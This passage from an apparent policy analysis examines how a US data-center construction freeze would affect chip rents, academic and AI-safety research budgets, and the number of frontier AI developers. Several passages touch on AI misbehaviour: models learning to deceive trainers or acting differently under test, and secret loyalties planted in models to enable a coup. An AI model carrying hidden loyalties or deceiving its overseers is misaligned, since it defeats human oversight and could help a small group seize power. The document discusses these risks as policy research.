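where e is now the elasticity of demand for AI output. If efficiency doubles, chip demand falls by 29 percent when e is 0.5 and rises by 41 percent when e is 1.5. In the second case, better software would push rents up during a freeze.

More efficient software helps a startup most when its product only has to be good enough. If a startup needs 300 chips to run a translation service and better software cuts that to 150, its chip costs stay the same even if rents double. A startup that has to match the best model gains much less, because a competitor with a million chips can use the same software. In 2026, while compute was scarce, the combined share of AI startup revenue going to the two largest startups, Anthropic and OpenAI, rose to 89 percent, according to The Information. Scarcity may not explain the increase, since both companies also had popular products and a lot of capital.

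## Academic and independent safety researchers

University and nonprofit researchers rent chips in the same market as startups, but they have no customers to cover higher prices. Some of them work on AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Other safety researchers work at frontier developers, where they share chips with the teams that build and sell the models.

### Dollars and chip-hours

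Higher rents immediately reduce the computing time of researchers with a fixed compute budget, but not of those with a fixed number of chips or chip-hours.

| Source of compute | Fixed in | Effect of higher rents |
|---|---|---|
| University cluster | Chips | None until the chips need replacing |
| Grant money spent on cloud rental | Dollars | Fewer hours |
| Donated cloud credits | Dollars | Fewer hours once the cloud company raises its prices |
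| Time on a public supercomputer | Chip-hours | Same hours, but probably a longer wait |
| Credits for a developer's models | Dollars | Depends on token prices, which can fall while rents rise |

A laboratory with a $100,000 grant could rent H100s for about 51,000 hours at $1.96 an hour. If the price rose 57 percent in a year to $3.08, close to Silicon Data's index in November 2026, the grant would cover about 32,500 hours, and the laboratory could run eight chips for five and a half months instead of almost nine. If a freeze then raised the price by another 34 to 79 percent, the range estimated earlier for a one-year freeze that allows refits, the grant would cover only 18,000 to 24,000 hours.

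A startup in this position can ask its investors for more money, but a professor usually has to win another grant, which has become harder. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that the share of proposals the US National Science Foundation (NSF) funded fell from 26 to 19 percent in fiscal year 2025.

Researchers at Columbia University can avoid the market price by using Empire AI, a supercomputing center that ten New York universities and research institutions share. According to Columbia University's *Empire AI*, an hour on one of the center's H100s costs 50 cents, and Columbia pays half. A new project can request up to 2,000 of these hours, enough to run eight chips for about ten days. The researcher pays $500 for the full 2,000 hours, which would cost more than $6,000 at $3.08 an hour.

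Funders could protect more researchers in the same way by awarding computing time along with money, because the funders would then bear the risk of a price rise. *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and the Mathematical and Physical Sciences (AI+MPS)* (2025) recommends awarding both, and describes public clouds as technically adequate for leading research but often prohibitively expensive.

Researchers who rely on donated computing time may lose some of it when the donation comes up for renewal. A cloud company that donates a million H100-hours gives up $1.96 million in rent at the old price and $3.08 million at the new one, so it may donate fewer hours next time. Donations can also influence what researchers study. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, warns that dependence on a few cloud companies may steer universities toward topics that suit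 those companies' platforms. The paper reviews other work and does not measure how often this happens.

### How many chips academics have

Researchers worried about unequal access to compute well before the 2026 shortage. Ahmed and Wahed argued in 2020 that the need for compute was "de-democratizing" AI research, and in 2024 Besiroglu and colleagues warned that it could weaken outside scrutiny of large models.

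Allen and Taufer cite a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time and 85 percent of respondents had no budget for cloud computing. The survey covered only about 50 researchers, but a much larger study found a similar figure.

*The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines 5,889 papers on large general-purpose models accepted by eight leading conferences between 2022 and 2024. The researchers used a language model to extract the number of GPUs from each paper and surveyed 229 lead authors to check the results. The median was four GPUs, but a few projects used so many that the mean was 46.

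Only about a sixth of the papers gave a GPU count, and those counts were often too low. For 140 papers, the researchers could compare the published count with what the author told them. In 46 percent, the author had used more GPUs than the paper listed, often for experiments left out of the final version, and in 15 percent the author had used fewer.

The study found no significant difference in GPU counts between academic and industry papers. Companies publish little about how they train their largest models, so this does not show that universities and companies have similar resources. When the researchers measured computing speed instead of counting chips, companies dominated the top of the range. OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, though most of its thousands of employees and hundreds of millions of users shared that computing power.

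*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimates that the share of AI supercomputer performance owned by governments and universities fell from about 60 percent in 2019 to about 15 percent in 2025, while companies' share rose from less than 40 percent to about 80 percent. Public researchers can still rent time on company machines, so they pay more when rents rise.

Hao and colleagues found that institutions with more computing power tended to publish more-cited work. The computing power may not be the cause, since, as they note, such institutions also have better reputations and connections. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) bases its title claim on a study of papers on language processing.

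Access is also unequal among universities. From 2014 to 2023, researchers at the most research-intensive US universities made up about 71 percent of the users of NSF's shared computing systems and used roughly three-quarters of the computing time, according to Allen and Taufer. A small college without its own cluster has fewer alternatives when cloud prices rise.

### Public computing programs

The main national program in the United States is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which the National Science Foundation (NSF) started as a pilot in January 2024. It gives researchers and teachers time on government computers, along with computing, models and data from more than 25 private partners, by NSF's count. The pilot served about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years.

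In September 2026, NSF awarded $35 million over five years for a center to run NAIRR. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch 2026) describes the center's job as coordinating suppliers, running a website where researchers can apply, and training users. The award is not mainly for chips. If all of it were spent on renting them, $7 million a year would cover about 260 H100s around the clock, at $3.08 an hour each.

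According to GovExec (2026), NAIRR is becoming a permanent part of NSF's research infrastructure, but it has no statute of its own, so it depends on NSF's priorities and annual budget. MeriTalk reports that a bipartisan group of senators reintroduced a bill in 2026 to establish NAIRR formally.

Other public capacity is growing. NSF announced a $100 million program for state and regional computing hubs in August, and in October Georgia Tech (2026) opened Nexus, an NSF-backed supercomputer, to researchers nationwide. But the National Academies' *Future Directions for NSF's Advanced Cyberinfrastructure* warns that the number of researchers who need such systems and the cost of hardware are rising faster than public investment.

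Empire AI is one of the larger state efforts, with more than $500 million in public and private funding. Its first system, Alpha, has 192 H100s and H200s. Its second, Beta, came online in August 2026 with 288 B200s. Together they amount to about 900 H100 equivalents, while OpenAI used nearly 2,000 times as much at the end of 2025. Each member institution's standard annual allocation equals about 80 H100s running around the clock. *Governor Hochul Announces Empire AI Beta Fully Online* (Governor's office, 2026) quotes a state legislator as saying that more than 300 projects were already waiting for Beta.

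Britain and the European Union have larger public machines. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) lists three British systems, ARCHER2, CSD3 and Isambard-AI. Isambard-AI, in Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, about six times Empire AI's present capacity. JUPITER, a German machine partly funded by the EU's supercomputing program, has about 24,000 chips of the same type. Researchers apply for time on these systems instead of paying market rent. Even JUPITER has about 1.4 percent of the compute that OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

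### Whether S. 4214 would stop public clusters

S. 4214 has no exemption for universities or research, so it could stop public clusters such as Empire AI from expanding. The consortium broke ground on a permanent building at the University at Buffalo on November 19, 2026. The building is expected to be operating in late summer 2028, according to UBNow's *Breaking ground on Empire AI’s permanent home* (2026). It will use up to 5 megawatts at first, according to Obando's *Gilbane breaks ground on $74.5M Empire AI New York data center* (2026). Buffalo Rising's *Local Contractors Wanted for $74.5 Million Empire AI Project at UB* (2026) gives its design limit as 15 megawatts.

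Fifteen megawatts is below the bill's 20-megawatt hardware threshold, but the building would still count as an AI data center, and the builders would have to stop work, if researchers there developed or ran AI models "at scale". At Nvidia's lower figure for chips per megawatt, 5 megawatts could power about 1,400 Rubin chips, or 12,600 H100e. Stopping construction could deprive New York's researchers of about 14 times as much compute as they have now, if the consortium could afford to fill the building with chips.

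A large university might also meet the hardware test by accident. The U.S. Senate bill treats connected sites with one owner as a single data center, so, read literally, it could cover a campus that draws more than 20 megawatts in total and has one liquid-cooled rack. A court might well reject that reading, but a university's lawyers would have to consider it before approving new servers.

Public clusters could struggle to get government funding even after the freeze. The law that ends it must bar government subsidies for building, upgrading or operating any AI data center built or upgraded afterward. The bill doesn't define "subsidy", but if government grants count, NSF could not pay for a new AI supercomputer unless Congress wrote an exception.

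New York's moratorium avoids these problems. The governor's order excludes facilities used primarily for research, accredited colleges and universities, and Empire AI by name, according to *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026), a client note from the law firm Davis Polk.

The export ban in S. 4214 has no research exemption either. Britain's Isambard-AI and Germany's JUPITER supercomputers both use Nvidia chips, so the two countries might need laws comparable to those the bill requires before they could import chips to expand them, though the existing machines would keep running.

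### What safety researchers need

Much published safety research needs very few chips. The experiments in *ThinkSafe* (2026), which trains models to reason more safely, ran on two H100s. *Ensemble Debates with Local Large Language Models for AI Alignment* (2025) had small models debate one another to improve their answers. A setup with models of 3.8 to 7 billion parameters, small enough for ordinary research hardware, achieved 67 percent of the largest improvement in the study.

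Renting two H100s at $3.08 an hour each costs about $4,500 a month. A 79 percent price rise would add about $3,600 a month, which is small compared with the cost of a research team. Projects of this size may be short of other things, such as time. In *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), a survey of AI safety and ethics experts about research with human participants, respondents ranked lack of time as a bigger obstacle than lack of funding. That kind of research uses little compute, so the ranking may not hold for researchers who train models.

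Other projects need access to a leading model rather than chips. A researcher who wants to know whether a model will help with a cyberattack, or behaves differently when it detects a test, can query it over the internet and pay by the token. *After the Award* (2026), a paper on academic access to frontier AI, cites researcher access programs at Anthropic and OpenAI. Like startups that buy model output, these researchers are more exposed to rationing than to chip rents. A developer short of capacity may limit free access.

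Interpretability research tries to identify what the numbers inside a model represent, but developers of closed models rarely let outsiders see those numbers, and money for chips does not solve this problem. Outsiders can study open-weight models instead, but the largest ones are expensive to run. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the model needs at least 13 chips, or in practice two eight-chip servers. Running both servers for 100 hours costs about $4,900 at $3.08 per chip per hour, and about $8,800 after a 79 percent increase.

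The research most exposed to a freeze requires training large models repeatedly, for instance to find out when a model learns to deceive its trainers or whether a safety method still works as models grow. In Hao and colleagues' data, papers on training models from scratch were the only group that used significantly more GPUs than others. An academic with four chips can run such experiments only on small models, and the results may not hold for larger ones.

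Some funders treat compute as a limit on safety research. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, which began in 2025, offered up to £5 million in Amazon cloud credits alongside its grants so researchers could run experiments that academics usually can't. The credits have a fixed monetary value, so they buy less computing when Amazon raises its prices.

### Safety teams inside AI companies

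Safety researchers at a frontier developer can use its best models and far more chips than academics can. But *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) points out that the developer's safety researchers compete for those chips with paying customers and with colleagues who make models more capable.

In July 2023 OpenAI tried to settle this competition by pledging 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Jan Leike, who co-led the team doing this research, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune later reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team never received the promised share.

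The pledge was also less generous than it sounded, because it covered a fixed stock of chips. If a developer's compute triples every year, 20 percent of what it had in mid-2023 is 1.3 percent of what it had at the end of 2025. Under a freeze, such a pledge would lose value more slowly.

Scarcity makes it more expensive for a company to keep such a promise. A manager who gives a safety team 1,000 H100s for a month gives up about $2.2 million in rent at $3.08 per chip per hour, or about $4 million if a freeze raises the price by 79 percent. Research on more capable models also uses chips that the company could rent out, but it could bring in future revenue. A company might still protect its safety work because it can't release a model that fails the company's own tests.

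Governments could require companies to reserve compute for safety. In 2024, Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. An inspector can count chips and often tell whether they are training a model or serving customers. Distinguishing safety research from capabilities research is much harder, and legitimate safety work can make models more capable.

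### Would safety research lose more than capabilities research?

Critics could argue that a freeze would hurt safety research most, because frontier developers can pay more for chips and grant-funded researchers can't. The earlier price formula gives a way to test this. Let R be total compute without a freeze divided by total compute with one. The freeze multiplies the price by R^(1/e), where e is the elasticity of demand, so a researcher with a fixed budget gets

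R^(−1/e)

times as many hours as without the freeze. Total compute is R^(−1) times as large. In the middle version of a one-year freeze, compute grows to 1.4 times its starting level instead of 2.5 times, so R is about 1.8.

| Elasticity of demand | Loss for a fixed grant | Loss in total compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 69% | 44% |
| 1 | 44% | 44% |
| 2 | 25% | 44% |

A researcher with a fixed grant therefore loses a larger share of compute than the average user only if e is below 1, which is most likely in the first months. Later, the researcher may lose a smaller share than average. But frontier developers are not average users. Those with their own chips or long contracts would lose little of their existing compute but most of their planned expansion.

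How much a freeze slows a project depends on how many chips the project needs, as well as on their price. A safety project that needs two chips can continue through almost any price rise, while a developer that planned to train a model on ten times as many chips as before can't do so if it can't get them. However, developers could respond to a freeze by putting more effort into better algorithms, and many experiments on algorithms also need few chips.

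Supporters of a freeze can reply that slower growth at the frontier would give safety researchers more time. A developer whose compute grows 2.5-fold each year would reach ten times its present level in 2.5 years. At 1.4-fold annual growth, that would take 6.8 years. Safety researchers would then have 2.7 times as long to prepare for models trained with that much compute, and would make more total progress in that time unless the freeze cut their yearly progress by more than 63 percent.

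Better algorithms weaken this argument. Suppose they triple what developers can do with each unit of compute every year, with or without a freeze. Developers would then reach the equivalent of a tenfold increase in compute in about 14 months without a freeze and 19 months with one. Safety researchers would get less done before that point under a freeze if their yearly progress fell by more than 29 percent. In the middle version of the freeze, a fixed grant buys 25 to 44 percent fewer chip-hours when e is between 1 and 2. Projects that depend mostly on people's time would probably lose less than 29 percent of their progress, but those that depend mostly on training large models might lose more.

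The extra time would also be shorter if the freeze ended early and developers quickly installed chips they had been saving for new buildings. The extra time would help less with dangers that appear only in more capable models, because researchers can't study those models until someone has trained them.

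## Whether a freeze would leave fewer frontier developers, and what that means for safety

OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX probably had more compute for frontier AI than any other developers at the end of 2025. A freeze that stayed in force would make it very hard for a sixth company to join them, and it could push out one or two of the five. But the number of frontier developers could also fall without a freeze, because OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding compute faster than the industry as a whole.

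### How a freeze could reduce the number

When rents rise, a developer that rents its compute pays more as it renews its contracts. Epoch AI cites reports that Anthropic's compute spending would reach about $6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, a rate of $24 billion a year, when its annualized revenue was approaching $45 billion. A one-year freeze that allows refits would raise rents by an estimated 34 to 79 percent, as calculated earlier. If Anthropic had to renew all its contracts at once, the same compute would then cost $32 billion to $43 billion a year. If only a third of them expired that year, it would pay about $3 billion to $6 billion more a year. A company growing that fast could probably pay this, but a developer whose models earn less per chip than the new rent would have to shrink.

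Owners could also keep more chips for their own models. Google had the equivalent of around 4 million H100s operating at the end of 2025, and about half served its cloud business. If Google moved half of that cloud capacity to DeepMind, DeepMind would have about 2.6 million, roughly one and a half times what OpenAI used. Anthropic, which rents from Google, might lose some of its supply. Google can make the same choice without a freeze, but then it can also build enough for both DeepMind and its cloud customers.

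A freeze would cause the most trouble for latecomers. xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023 and which is now part of SpaceX, rented compute from Oracle at first. It then built its own data centers in Memphis, which had computing power equivalent to about 550,000 Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2025. A freeze would prevent a new company from building its own data centers as xAI did. To get as much compute as OpenAI used at the end of 2025, a newcomer would need roughly 690 megawatts of existing data center capacity, even if it used Nvidia's Rubin chips. That is nearly 5 percent of the capacity operating in the United States in early 2026, and other companies already occupy it.

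A developer that can't afford to renew might sell itself to a company that has chips. *The AI Data Center Race and Big Tech Monopoly Power* (Mitchell and Farrell, 2026), a paper for the Institute for Local Self-Reliance, describes a variant called an "acqui-hire". The buyer hires a startup's key people and licenses its technology, which can avoid a merger review. In 2024 Microsoft hired Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of the AI developer Inflection, to lead its own AI products.

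A freeze would make it easier for companies that own compute to demand exclusive deals. The AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* describes how Microsoft once supplied OpenAI with cheap compute in return for exclusivity. OpenAI has since been able to sign contracts with Oracle, Google and Amazon because those companies had capacity to offer or were building it.

### What would keep competitors in business

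Long contracts would protect the largest renters for a time, and renters could also make owners compete for their business. If Google refused to renew a contract, Amazon or CoreWeave could profit by taking the customer, provided it had chips becoming available.

Some compute owners would lose money by driving out a developer that rents from them. Suppose OpenAI earns $10 from an hour's use of a chip and pays Microsoft $4 in rent. Under the 20 percent revenue share that AI Now described in 2025, Microsoft receives another $2. Microsoft would gain by refusing OpenAI only if it could earn more than $6 from that hour with its own models. Google and Amazon own shares in Anthropic, so they have a similar reason to keep renting chips to it.

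When compute is scarce, the highest bidder may be a developer that owns almost none. Epoch AI thinks Anthropic may be paying a large premium for the chips it rents from SpaceX. *Resolved*, a guide for competitive debaters, instead repeats the commentator Stefan Bauschard's argument that scarce compute "flows to whoever can pay the most", meaning the military, hyperscalers and big finance.

That deal helps a leading renter keep up with companies that own their chips, but it may not keep the number of frontier developers from falling. Under a freeze, SpaceX would have to give up compute for its own models to make the same deal. A few such deals would leave fewer frontier developers even if every owner were willing to rent to competitors.

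Open-weight models would limit the harm to customers. Epoch AI describes models such as DeepSeek's as not too far behind the leaders, and anyone with enough chips can run them. An American construction freeze also wouldn't stop Chinese developers from building data centers, though they would still need chips. A freeze could therefore reduce the number of American frontier developers without reducing the number of capable models worldwide. In *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, Marciniak (2026) agrees that open-weight models and rented capacity lower some barriers to entry, but argues that newcomers still depend on advanced chips, large clouds and other companies' distribution channels.

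### The comparison with continued building

Supporters of a freeze can reply that unrestricted building has not produced an open market, so a freeze should be compared with a boom that a few companies dominate. AI Now makes the most detailed case for that view. As developers trained ever larger models, they came to depend on whoever had the most chips. Amazon, Google and Microsoft can lose money on AI for years while smaller companies fail, and they also have advantages in data, talent and distribution. Google, for instance, could offer its Gemini model to millions of people who already used its search engine. Even companies that seem to challenge the hyperscalers depend on them. When CoreWeave went public in 2025, its filings showed that it relied almost entirely on large technology companies such as Microsoft.

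According to AI Now Institute's *Artificial Power*, Stability AI and Inflection looked like serious challengers at the start of 2023, along with OpenAI and Anthropic. Two years later, the institute listed the key players as Microsoft, Google, Meta, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic. Companies were free to build data centers throughout, but Stability and Inflection had dropped off the list and xAI was the only young company to join it. Few new competitors emerged even without a freeze, but the example also supports critics of a freeze, since one would have blocked xAI's data centers.

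Mitchell and Farrell describe the boom as a race by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft to control AI and extend their monopoly power. They argue that OpenAI and Anthropic "depend entirely on the dominant tech platforms" for computing and capital. This is overstated, because OpenAI also rents from Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic has begun buying its own chips. Mitchell and Farrell recommend separating cloud companies from AI developers and blocking acquisitions by the largest technology companies, but they do not call for a national moratorium.

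The sponsors of S. 4214 are more concerned with who makes decisions about AI than with market shares. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office presents the bill as a way to give "democracy a chance to catch up". At the press conference announcing it, Sanders said a moratorium would allow time to make sure AI works for everyone, "not just the very few", according to The Washington Times (2026). Food & Water Watch's *500+ Groups from 47 States Call for Nationwide AI Data Center Moratorium* (2026) quotes a letter to Congress that lists economic concentration among AI's harms, though the letter is mainly about energy, water and pollution.

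Recent growth rates partly support the comparison made by the freeze's supporters. In Epoch AI's simple illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic quadruple their compute each year while the world total triples. The table applies those rates to the five developers for two years, assuming that the other three grow at the world rate.

| Developer | Compute at the end of 2025, as a share of OpenAI's | After two more years of growth |
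|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 100% | 100% |
| Google DeepMind | 91% | 51% |
| Anthropic | 68% | 68% |
| Meta | 57% | 32% |
| SpaceX | 36% | 20% |

If a frontier developer needs at least a third as much compute as the leader, continued growth cuts the number from five to three, while a freeze that held everyone in place would keep all five. The one-third cutoff is arbitrary, and Meta and SpaceX are both spending heavily to catch up, so the table may exaggerate how far they would fall behind. But critics can't assume that five developers would remain if Congress did nothing.

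A freeze would probably change the ranking of frontier developers more than their number. OpenAI and Anthropic, which gain ground in the table, rent nearly all their compute, so they would be the most exposed when their contracts expired. A long freeze would favor developers whose parent companies own chips, and Google would have the best chance of leading after one. Continued building tends to favor the developers with the fastest-growing revenue, so without a freeze OpenAI or Anthropic would have the best chance.

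AI Now's point that cloud companies benefit from scarce compute also supports the critics, since a freeze would make compute scarcer. AI Now doesn't address this when it recommends a federal moratorium, which it justifies by citing utility bills and developers' habit of moving blocked projects to places with weaker rules. The institute makes a good case that continued building would leave a few companies in control of AI, but offers no evidence that a freeze would make control less concentrated.

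### Ownership, development and political influence

Much of the disagreement arises because people use "concentration" to describe who owns the chips, who builds the best models and who can influence government. A freeze could increase concentration in one of these senses while reducing it in another.

The most direct effect of a freeze would be to largely stop the hyperscalers' combined share of AI compute from rising. But it would also make every share more valuable. A company with 25 percent of a scarce resource may have more power over its customers than a company with 30 percent of a plentiful one.

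The effect on development would come later, as contracts expired and owners decided what to do with their chips, so development could become more concentrated even if ownership did not. Counting models can miss concentration because, as Marciniak points out, customers may have several models to choose from that all depend on the same cloud provider or chip supplier.

A freeze's effect on political influence is the hardest to predict. Balanced Economy Project's *Big Finance and Big Tech are Looting the AI Boom* argues that technology companies and financiers have captured governments and lawmakers. If Congress passed a freeze over their opposition, that would show their influence had limits. Under the freeze, companies could no longer win favors by offering a state a new data center campus. But owners of existing compute who collected scarcity rents would have more money for lobbying, and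 some would have a reason to keep the freeze going, just as New York's taxi owners had a reason to keep the number of medallions fixed.

These distinctions matter most to people who support a freeze because they distrust large technology companies. Someone who wants to protect a river or keep electricity bills down can weigh entrenchment, as a side effect, against the benefits. If the aim is to reduce the companies' power, a freeze that increased it would defeat its purpose. ZNetwork's *Is the AI Industry Reformable?*, an essay from the left, criticizes the Sanders bill for accepting the existing framework of Big Tech.

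The sponsors of S. 4214 could accept some entrenchment for a while if the freeze led to strong laws on safety, jobs and utility bills. The bill would in effect end the freeze in return for companies accepting those laws, so it pressures only companies that want to build. Amazon, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic would have strong reasons to accept, while Google, the hyperscaler most likely to gain from scarcity, would have less reason to. As old contracts expired and more owners of compute could charge higher rents, the pressure on those owners would weaken too.

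### Whether fewer competitors would be more careful

Having fewer developers might be good for safety. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built a mathematical model of a race to create the first very powerful AI and found that adding competitors usually makes a disaster more likely.

In the model, n teams compete. Each team's capability, c, is a random number between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. Each team chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so a team can get ahead by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a competitor's success at 1 − h, where h measures hostility between teams. If h is 1, a team considers a competitor's success as bad as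 a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. All the teams choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning rather than losing is worth s × h. But the cut also raises the chance of disaster by ε if the team would have won anyway, which has an expected cost of ε/n. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

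s × h / µ = 1/n, so s = µ / (h × n)

If the formula gives a number above 1, every team takes full precautions. Otherwise, safety falls as the number of teams, n, rises, because each team is less likely to win and so expects to lose less by taking fewer precautions.

The results also depend on µ, which measures how much capability matters compared with taking risks. A team that drops all its precautions can overcome the largest possible gap in capability when µ is 1, but only a fifth of that gap when µ is 5. The table gives the chance of disaster when h is 0.5, calculated from the model's formulas.

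| What each team knows | 3 teams, µ = 1 | 5 teams, µ = 1 | 3 teams, µ = 5 | 5 teams, µ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No one's capability | 33% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 63% | 72% | 1.6% | 1.3% |
| Everyone's capability | 53% | 67% | 14% | 22% |

Extra teams lower the risk in only one of these comparisons, where µ is 5 and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to beat four competitors than two. Real developers fall somewhere between the last two rows, because they can test one another's released models but not the unreleased ones.

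Armstrong and colleagues suggest that the most helpful way to reduce the number of AI teams is to encourage them to merge. Mitchell and Farrell want regulators to block large technology companies' mergers and acquisitions. The recommendations conflict because the first is meant to reduce careless competition and the second to limit private power.

The model gives only limited support for a freeze, even if a freeze would leave fewer developers. When companies can't add data centers, moving chips from safety tests to training is one of the few ways left to gain on a competitor. In the model, that would amount to a lower µ. With no information and µ at 1, going from five teams to three cuts the risk from 60 to 33 percent. If µ also fell to 0.5, the risk with three teams would be 67 percent, higher than the original 60 percent.

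The model behind these percentages has one race with one winner, and its teams differ only in capability, so the percentages are not forecasts. Real developers release new AI models every few months, can learn from small failures, and may lose customers or face lawsuits when something goes wrong. More than one of them could also cause a disaster.

Fewer developers might find it easier to agree to slow down. The Sanders announcement cites Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic as saying they would favor a pause or slowdown if others joined. An agreement among five companies requires trust between ten pairs of competitors, while an agreement among three requires it between three pairs. A construction freeze would achieve part of what such an agreement would by limiting every company's supply of data centers at once, but each company could still race with the chips it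 had.

### The dangers of concentrated control

In the race model, the outcome is a success whenever the winner's AI works as intended, regardless of what the winner does with it.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could let a small group, or even one person, seize control of a country. Coups have usually needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who could refuse. If AI systems could do their work, the plotters would need far fewer people. They describe several ways this could happen. A leader could deploy AI systems openly loyal to that leader instead of to the law. Someone at an AI developer could give its systems secret loyalties that are hard to detect. A few people could also gain exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at designing weapons, planning strategy or breaking into computers.

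The danger of exclusive access depends most on the number of developers. If five companies have similar models, a government or a competitor can use one to defend against misuse of another, but if one company is far ahead, the other models may not be good enough for this. A freeze would therefore reduce the danger if it kept the leading companies close in capability, and increase it if it left Google with most of the usable compute.

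Having fewer developers has a less clear effect on the risk from secret loyalties. Suppose each developer independently has a 5 percent chance of producing a model with a secret loyalty. The chance that at least one does is 23 percent with five developers and 10 percent with two, but the chance that all of them do is about 3 in 10 million with five and 1 in 400 with two. Fewer developers are therefore safer if a single compromised model is enough for a coup, while more are safer if the defenders only need one model they can trust.

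Having fewer developers would probably weaken outside scrutiny. Marciniak warns that academics may lack the compute to check companies' claims about their best models. Competitors have that compute and a commercial reason to expose one another's exaggerations. With the same staff, a regulator could watch three companies more closely than five, but it would have fewer models to compare when judging whether a safety problem was avoidable.

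Marciniak is most worried about private power when people need a service, can't easily replace its provider, can't see how the provider makes decisions and have no way to appeal them. A freeze would make providers harder to replace, and therefore harder for a government to punish. If hospitals, banks and the military all relied on two developers, and neither had spare chips to serve the other's customers, officials would hesitate to suspend a model even after it failed a safety test.

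## Freeze designs that change who receives the gains

A legislature can limit AI compute without giving all the extra profit from scarcity to the companies that owned data centers when the law passed. It could sell the right to expand, tax that profit, or reserve chips for particular users. Most of these rules do more to redistribute the money than to change who gets the chips.

### An example with 100,000 chips

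Suppose a freeze limits a country to 100,000 identical chips. One large owner already runs 80,000 and can add the other 20,000 by refitting its sites. It uses some for its own AI models and rents the rest to a university and a startup entering the market. Each chip runs 7,000 hours a year and costs $2 an hour to own and run.

The owner's AI division would spend $240,000 an hour on compute, the entrant $140,000 and the university $20,000, whatever the price, so the elasticity of demand is 1. Without a freeze, competing builders would hold the price near $2 an hour per chip, and the three would use 200,000 chips. With only 100,000 chips under the freeze, the price is $4, and the entrant and the university get half as many chips. The owner's scarcity rent is $2 an hour on every chip, or $1.4 billion a year, if its own use is counted at the market price.

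| Design | Price per chip-hour | Entrant's chips | University's chips | Owner's rent per year | Public revenue per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No freeze | $2.00 | 70,000 | 10,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Plain freeze | $4.00 | 35,000 | 5,000 | $1.40 billion | 0 |
| Auction of permits for the last 20,000 chips | $4.00 | 35,000 | 5,000 | $1.12 billion | $280 million |
| Auction of allowances for all chips | $4.00 | 35,000 | 5,000 | 0 | $1.40 billion |
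| Tax of $1 per chip-hour | $4.00 | 35,000 | 5,000 | $700 million | $700 million |
| 10,000 chips reserved for the university at $2 | $4.22 | 33,200 | 10,000 | $1.40 billion | 0 |
| University cluster exempt from the cap | $3.80 | 36,800 | 10,000 | $1.26 billion | 0 |

### Auctioned permits and limits on large owners

The government could auction permits for the last 20,000 chips and require the owner to buy permits too before it refits. Each permit allows its holder to earn $2 an hour above cost, so bidders would pay up to $14,000 a year for one. Compute would still cost $4 an hour, because neither the number of chips nor the demand has changed. An entrant that wins permits pays $2 an hour for each permit and $2 an hour for each chip, so it saves nothing, but no competitor can take its chips away.

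The regulator can learn what permits are worth from the bids without knowing anyone's costs, but it needs a good measure of compute. If permits are in megawatts, holders can add compute without buying more permits by installing more efficient chips.

The large owner might win every permit at auction. If keeping a permit from the entrant protects customers worth another 50 cents an hour, the owner can bid $2.50 against the entrant's $2. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority considered this problem for airport slots, which airlines largely keep from year to year. Its *Why we're advocating the case for change in airline slots* (2019) supports auctions but warns that large airlines may bid aggressively to entrench themselves, and suggests limiting how many slots large incumbents can keep or add.

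Such limits are common in auctions of radio spectrum for mobile phones. Analysys Mason, a consulting firm, found that 19 of 22 countries that auctioned one group of frequencies capped each company's holdings. Canada went further in 2008 and reserved 40 of 105 megahertz for newcomers. Hyndman and Parmeter (2011), in *Efficiency or Competition?*, estimate that the auction would have raised about 10 percent more without the reservation.

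The telecom commentator Goldberg writes in *Is Canada's approach to spectrum policy driving up the costs of wireless services?* that the reserved spectrum in a later Canadian auction sold for 71 percent less than the large carriers paid. With that discount, the entrant in the example would pay 58 cents an hour for each permit instead of $2. The treasury would collect $81 million a year instead of $280 million, and the entrant would keep the difference whether it used the chips or rented them out at $4.

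It's unclear how much Canadian customers gained. The Government of Canada (2014) reported that average wireless prices had fallen 22 percent since 2008, but that figure includes the effects of everything else that changed in those years. Goldberg, in *Spectrum set-asides*, cites a 2023 paper by the economists Kent Fellows and Jeffrey Church, who estimate that the reservation cut quality-adjusted prices by only 1 to 2 percent. They estimate that consumers gained $932 million, and that giving the spectrum to the large carriers would have produced $5.9 billion to $8.2 billion in benefits because service would have been better. That result may not apply to compute, because a chip does about the same work for an entrant as for a hyperscaler, except in the largest training runs.

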